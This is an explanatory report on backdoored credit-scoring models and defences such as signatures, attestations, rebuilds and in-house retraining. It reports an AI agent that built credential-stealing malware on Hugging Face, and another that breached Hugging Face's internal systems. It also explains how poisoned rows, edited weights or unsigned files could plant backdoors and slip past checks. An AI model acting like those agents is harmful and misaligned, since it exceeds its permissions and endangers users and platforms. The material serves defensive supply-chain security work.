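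JFrog, another security company, found a fake language model containing a credential stealer on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation. The model's configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had allowed the repository to supply its own code. Storing the weights in a safe format would not have prevented this. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model and exposed its own passwords by testing it on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

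*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a repository contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file from March 2026 that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. Every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or not finished its check.

None of these repositories was disguised as a credit model. The closest connection to finance is a campaign against Vietnamese financial firms. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers stored malware in a Hugging Face dataset repository and downloaded it from there. The attack did not require any bank to load a model.

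An attacker who broke into the hub itself could do more serious harm by replacing a file under its genuine publisher's name. In July 2026 an AI agent got into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its published software packages were clean, but was still investigating. Buyers mostly had to take the company's word for this, except where a publisher's signature let them check the file themselves.

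### Confirmed cases in lending

*Outsourced Intelligence*, a February 2026 personal blog essay about AI that companies buy from vendors, says there are no publicly confirmed cases of a vendor's credit-scoring model secretly approving fraudulent loans. The claim isn't based on a systematic search of court records or incident databases. It is consistent with research on backdoors in models that use tabular data, which relies on experiments and doesn't cite a real attack on a lender.

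The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare if few attacks would become public. Suppose criminals had used 29 backdoored credit models and each had a 1 in 10 chance of being exposed. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that there were fewer than 29. If each had only a 1 in 100 chance, there could have been nearly 300 cases with the same 5% chance of hearing about none. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, but there are reasons to think it is low.

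The lender would first have to notice the losses, and twenty extra defaults among 2,500 look like ordinary variation. It would then have to trace them to the model and establish that somebody had planted the behaviour. *Outsourced Intelligence* gives the example of a system that approved 87% of applications in one quarter and 79% in the next. The economy, a change in applicants or tampering could explain the fall. Even a lender with proof might settle privately with its vendor, since publicity could embarrass both and encourage other fraudsters. Outsiders can't check for themselves, because they can download and inspect the files on a public hub but not a bank's scoring model.

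There are also reasons to think the attack really is rare. A fraudster can lie about income or use a stolen identity without corrupting a model. The attackers on Hugging Face mostly went after passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which they can turn into money much sooner than they could get a loan by poisoning a model that a lender might install months later. The large banks in the ECB's workshops said they developed their credit models in-house, which gives a dishonest supplier fewer opportunities.

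The lack of reported cases is strongest as evidence against crude backdoors that many borrowers have used, because lenders would struggle to overlook hundreds of defaulted loans with the same unusual amount, term and purpose for long. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that a few people used carefully, and no evidence against one that nobody has used yet.

### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

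Leytes (2026) had no real case to study, so *Cyber-Financial Contagion* simulates how an attack on one AI vendor might spread through the banking system. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software to financial firms. The simulation contains 60 invented vendors and 220 invented banks, and the largest vendor serves 194 of the banks.

Each day, a compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering and may infect any other vendor that shares a bank with it. Banks that depend on compromised vendors become impaired, more often if they rely heavily on AI. Badly impaired banks pass losses to the banks that lent to them, and a bank defaults when the losses it receives exceed a set share of its capital. The table gives averages over 150 runs.

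| Importance of the first vendor attacked | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks in default | Loss, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Medium | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In a separate run, Leytes attacked ten unimportant vendors at once. Only about 27 banks became impaired and the loss was close to zero, so in this model the damage depends more on how many banks share a vendor than on how many vendors fail. That is plausible for real banks too, but the simulation can't confirm it because Leytes built the concentration of vendors into the invented data. Leytes also warns against reading any of the figures as a forecast for a real institution.

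The figures are even less informative about backdoors, because the simulation treats a backdoor, an outage and a theft of customer data as the same event. It also assumes that a compromise spreads easily from vendor to vendor. A vendor shares a bank with about 41 others on average, and has a 10% chance of infecting each of them per day. With a daily recovery rate of 0.18, the first vendor would infect roughly 0.10 × 41 / 0.18, or 23, others before recovering. A worm might spread like that, but a backdoor in one company's credit model wouldn't copy itself into another company's software.

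The simulation's timing also does not fit a backdoor. An 18% daily chance of recovery means that a vendor fixes the problem in five or six days on average, whereas an unnoticed backdoor could stay in place for years. The simulation covers 30 days, and a borrower who never intends to repay would barely have missed a first instalment by then. At 9,000 dollars a loan, it would take about 179 million fraudulent loans to lose 1,612 billion dollars, so a loss of that size would have to come from failing services and banks, not from triggered approvals.

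## Designs for provenance: signatures, build records and retraining

Provenance is a verifiable record of who made an artifact, from what data and code, and whether anyone has changed it since. A good record keeps outsiders from swapping or editing a file unnoticed, and it limits the places where a backdoor could have entered. Most provenance designs can't show whether the model's makers were honest.

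### One scorecard, from training table to server

Suppose a vendor fits a logistic scorecard to 100,000 past loans and delivers four files: the weights, a table that gives each of 5,000 employers a risk number, the preprocessing settings and the scoring program. In an earlier example, an attacker planted a backdoor by lowering one employer's risk number.

The vendor first computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Lowering one employer's entry produces an entirely different hash, so the lender can detect the edit by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the vendor's. But the lender has to get the vendor's hash by a route the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash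 printed beside it.

A digital signature solves this problem for all later deliveries, because the lender only has to obtain the vendor's public key safely once. The main format for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing program lists every file with its hash and then signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged.

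Signing the whole list matters because many organisations sign only some of their files, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and settings outside the signature. Signing the entire bundle and checking it at the time of use would block the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs. In the scorecard example, signing only the weights would leave the employer table unprotected.

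The lender also has to check who signed the model. The impostor who copied OpenAI's model card could have signed his repository too, under his own name. The OpenSSF format accepts company certificates, plain keys, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log.

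The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a signature is among a million entries, the log's operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is about a million. The log can't stop a thief from signing with the vendor's stolen credentials, but it lets the vendor notice a signature it didn't make, provided somebody monitors the log.

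The vendor can also sign attestations, which are statements that a given step took place with given inputs and outputs. For the scorecard, the cleaning step records the hashes of the raw and cleaned tables. The fitting step records the hashes of the cleaned table, the program and the resulting weights, and the packaging step records the four delivered files. The lender checks that each step started with exactly what the previous one produced. This check would detect 200 poisoned rows added between cleaning and fitting, because the two recorded hashes of the cleaned table would differ, but it would miss rows that were already in the raw table.

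A bill of materials lists what went into the model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes one for AI that covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The list doesn't verify anything by itself, but it helps identify affected models once someone finds a problem. If a data supplier admits that its March delivery was corrupt, the lender can look up which models used it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case where such records were missing. In 2023, researchers found images of child abuse in a public training collection and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it, but no software connected the collection to those models.

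The lender's server should make the last check each time it loads the scorecard, because an intruder could alter the file in the lender's own storage. A valid signature isn't enough. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that anything the trusted signer ever signed will pass, including an outdated version or a different model. An attacker could therefore restore an old scorecard with a known flaw. The lender can prevent this by specifying the hash it expects.

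The server must also refuse to start if the signature is missing, since an attacker who can replace a file can also delete its signature. Kliukovkin warns that a setting that only reports failures provides no protection. Even a strict check leaves a short gap afterward in which another program on the same server could alter the files.

### What the checks cost

Hashing a file during the download adds almost nothing to the delivery time. Kliukovkin measured an increase of less than 0.1% for files of up to 140 gigabytes, the size of a large language model. Hashing after the download added 7% for a 14-gigabyte file and 53% for a 140-gigabyte one, which didn't fit in memory, so the computer had to read it from disk again. The measurements don't include the time needed to verify signatures.

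Kliukovkin made them to support his own proposal to build the checks into KServe, a widely used platform for running models. The proposal is still under review. Red Hat distributes a tool that can verify signatures when a model starts, but operators have to point it at each model themselves.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a design for checking artifacts as a computer loads them into a graphics processor's memory. The paper reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry splits the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, depending on the model and the hash function. A lender with a tree ensemble hardly needs this, because even an ordinary processor would hash a 5-megabyte file in about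 0.02 seconds.

Sentry's method for training data is more relevant to credit scoring. It hashes every record separately and adds up the hashes for each supplier, dropping any overflow. For two sets of records A and B with none in common, the totals satisfy

H(A and B together) = H(A) + H(B)

The order of addition doesn't matter, so a lender could shuffle rows from several suppliers together and still confirm that each supplier's share was complete and unaltered. It could also add or remove a row without hashing the rest again. Verifying the signatures of 128 suppliers took 128 milliseconds. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the total time spent loading, checking and preparing image data, and 5% for text data. Gan and Ghodsi assume that suppliers are honest, so if a supplier poisoned its rows before signing them, the rows would still pass verification.

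*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs, covers a model's whole life and requires trust in fewer parties. It allows for the possibility that the cloud provider, the model hub or even the model's maker may be dishonest. Each step runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what it ran, called an attestation. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for the step's inputs, so a verifier can trace the model back to its data.

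In preliminary tests on adapting two kinds of language model, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%. The added time for a scorecard is unknown, though a few extra seconds would hardly matter. Atlas depends on a sound processor and an honest log operator, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. A vendor could also feed a poisoned table into a perfectly isolated training run. Atlas would record the table's hash correctly, so the verifier would have to know that it was the wrong table to detect the poisoning.

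### Who signs models, and what the hubs record

A few large publishers have adopted the OpenSSF format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that automatically signed each upload under the uploader's account. Someone who steals an account's password could therefore upload a poisoned model with a valid signature. None of these programmes is specific to credit scoring.

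Records of how models were made are much less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% listed any training dataset, and 29.6% listed the model they were based on. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. Most of these models are probably hobby projects or copies, so the models a business would consider may be better documented than these percentages suggest.

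Automatically generated bills of materials are often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) analysed about 97,500 of them. They followed the required format and usually had the basic fields, but they often lacked information that the publisher had never supplied, such as technical limitations and intended use.

Even popular models can lack complete build records. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of compressed language models, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded the full software environment used to produce the compressed file, although 19 named the version of the compression program. This is partly because the file format has no field for this information.

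A lender might use a compressed language model to read bank statements. The original developer may have signed the full model, but that signature doesn't cover the compressed version, which somebody else usually produces. Converting a credit model to another format also leaves the new file without a valid signature, but the lender can fix this by doing the conversion itself and signing the output.

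### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only who signed a model. If a vendor's employee lowers one employer's entry before the vendor signs the file, the lender's signature check will still succeed. Liu and Tsai make the same point about a dishonest compressor, who can sign a backdoored file as easily as a clean one.

An honest vendor can also supply a poisoned model with valid attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training system, which then issues valid attestations for a poisoned training run because the run did take place there. They cite the 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, as a case where a compromised build system released malicious software through its normal process.

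A signature still has some value against a dishonest vendor. It ties the vendor to one exact file, so the vendor can't later claim that someone else altered the scorecard. This could help a lender recover its losses and might deter some insiders.

The table compares the methods, assuming that whoever swaps the file or alters the update doesn't have the vendor's signing key, and that the training rows were poisoned before the first recorded step.

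| Method | File swapped in transit | Altered update | Poisoned rows | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash obtained separately | Detects it | Detects it, if the lender gets a new hash for each version | No | No |
| Signature over all files | Detects it | Detects it, but accepts an older signed version | No | No |
| Public log | Only together with a signature | Can reveal signatures the vendor didn't make | No | No |
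| Attestations written by the trainer | Only if they cover the delivered files | Same | No | No, since he can write false ones |
| Attestations from trusted hardware | Detects it | Detects it | No | Detects a departure from the agreed code or data |
| Bill of materials | No | No | No, but helps find affected models later | No |
| Rebuilding or a proof of training | Detects it | Detects it | No | Detects a departure from the agreed procedure |
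| Retraining in house | Avoids the vendor's file | Avoids it | No | Avoids him |

### Rebuilding the model

A lender that has the training table, the code and the random seed (the number that fixes all random choices in training) can rebuild the model and compare its hash with the original's. Software developers already check packages this way. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when testers rebuild them under deliberately varied conditions.

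Retraining a large neural network doesn't reproduce exactly the same weights, even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. A mismatch between the original and retrained weights therefore doesn't prove tampering.

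Credit models are easier to rebuild. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so two untampered fits to the same data should agree to many decimal places. Retraining a tree ensemble usually reproduces it if the lender uses the same software version, settings, seed and type of processor. If any of these differ, rounding can change which of two nearly tied splits is chosen, and everything below that split changes too.

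Liu and Tsai's experiments suggest that it is risky to accept a rebuilt model that is only nearly identical to the original. They tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. After they supplied a compiler setting and a detailed compression recipe that the repositories hadn't listed, seven of the eight came out identical on standard PC processors. When they allowed for harmless differences between environments, randomly placed tampering could go unnoticed in up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test altogether. The seventy-leaf edit in the earlier example also changed 0.2% of a tree ensemble's leaves, so a lender that tolerated differences on that scale could miss it.

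An exact match between the rebuilt file and the vendor's file is strong evidence, even if the lender tried several settings to get it. But it proves only that this training table, code and seed produced this file. If 200 rows of the table are poisoned, the rebuilt scorecard has the same backdoor and the same hash. Doctored random numbers can also plant a backdoor in some neural networks, so the lender can choose the seed itself after the vendor has committed to the code.

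### Checking that the training was correct

A lender with the table can verify a scorecard without fitting it again. In plain logistic regression, the best weights satisfy one equation for each column j:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢⱼ = 0

Here pᵢ is the estimated default probability of loan i, yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and xᵢⱼ is the loan's value in column j. For a yes-or-no column such as home repair, the equation means that the predicted number of defaults among home-repair loans equals the actual number in the training table.

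Suppose the table has 10,000 home-repair loans, each with a 5% estimated risk, and 500 of them defaulted. If someone subtracts 0.7 from the home-repair weight, the scorecard predicts about 255 defaults. A hold-out test could also reveal an error this large, but chance affects its result. The equation holds exactly on the training table, apart from rounding, so it reveals much smaller edits. If the vendor fitted the weights with a penalty, the two sides of the equation differ by an amount the lender can calculate. A vendor that rounds its weights to whole points would have to supply the unrounded ones.

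A similar check works for XGBoost. With its usual settings, the value of each leaf is

leaf = −η · G / (H + λ)

G is the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) over the training rows that reach the leaf, where pᵢ is the estimate from the earlier trees. H is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the same rows, η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty. If no row reaches a leaf, G is zero and the leaf's value should be zero, so a planted leaf with a value of −0.04 would stand out. When each tree uses a random sample of the rows, the lender also needs the seed to know which rows were sampled.

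The leaf check alone doesn't rule out a dishonest trainer, who could choose odd splits that pick out a few genuine borrowers who happened to repay. The resulting leaf values would be arithmetically correct. Rerunning the training would expose those splits. Neither check detects poisoned rows, because the weights and leaves then correctly fit the poisoned table.

Vendors often can't share their training data because it contains other people's loan records. The proof of correct training that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest could in principle work without revealing any of those records. But the proof takes a lot of computation to produce, and a lender that never sees the data can't search it for poison. Trusted hardware, as in Atlas, needs much less computation, but the lender still can't search the data if it stays secret. An independent auditor with access to the data could search it on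 the lender's behalf.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose combining the methods. A verifier would recompute every step that gives the same result each time, such as cleaning and packaging, and rely on attestations only for training that can't be repeated exactly. For a scorecard, the verifier would have to trust almost nothing except the data.

### Retraining in house

If a lender has suitable data, the simplest way to avoid a tampered model file is to train its own model using the vendor's list of fields and settings. XGBoost can train on 100,000 loans in seconds, so the computation costs almost nothing. The main costs are the data and the staff to prepare it and validate the model, which is why a small lender might buy a model instead.

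Retraining removes edited leaves, altered weights and anything hidden in the vendor's scoring program. The lender must also recalculate the preprocessing, since reusing the vendor's employer table would bring back the backdoor in the running example. Retraining still depends on outside software. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages behind a set of 48 common open-source AI projects. A program for training trees needs far fewer, but one tampered package could still alter every model the lender builds.

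Retraining does not remove a backdoor if the training data is poisoned. XGBoost models learned the CatBack backdoor through ordinary training on poisoned tables, and a lender that bought such a table and trained on it carefully would also get a backdoored model.

A lender that recorded which supplier provided each row could run a further check. With ten suppliers, it could train ten more models in about two minutes, leaving out one supplier's rows each time. If an applicant's estimated risk jumped from 2% to 18% when one supplier's rows were missing, that supplier's data would be worth inspecting. This check is untested. It would work only on applications that carry the trigger, and it would fail if several suppliers had passed on the same poisoned records. Leaving out an honest supplier that covers an unusual group of borrowers could also cause large changes.

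Loan outcomes used for training are safest when they come from the lender's own accounts, but a lender entering a new market has no past loans there.

A lender can't realistically retrain a pre-trained network such as TabPFN from scratch, so it has to rely on the hash or signature of the official file and on the honesty of the company that trained it.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Systems that assess companies for loans fall outside this category. It is less clear whether the simplest logistic scorecards count as AI under the Act, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest that some basic uses of regression don't.

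Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, attestations or any particular detector.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. If the vendor planted the backdoor, it is also the party responsible for preventing the attack. A lender that only uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. A lender takes on the provider's duties if it builds the model itself, puts its own name on it or modifies it substantially. The provider's technical documentation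 must describe where the training data came from, but the Act requires this documentation for the authorities and doesn't give the lender a right to all of it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks and many other regulated financial firms, but not every lender. These firms remain responsible for what their technology suppliers do and must keep a register of their contracts with them. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A bank could use that right to ask for training records or a supervised rebuild. DORA also requires firms to record, test and approve changes to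 their systems, which should include new versions of a scoring model.

DORA defines a technology service as one that the supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A hosted scoring service clearly qualifies, but a one-time purchase of a model file or a free download from a hub may not. If it doesn't, the lender would have audit rights only if it negotiated them, but it would still have to control the change to its own systems.

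In 2026, the US Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had shaped how American banks validate models, with non-binding guidance that doesn't discuss deliberate tampering. In joint guidance from 2023 on outside suppliers, also non-binding, regulators asked banks to examine a supplier's security and consider audit rights in their contracts. A small American lender will probably have to write its own contract terms if it wants a signature over every file, access to the training table or a rebuild by an auditor.
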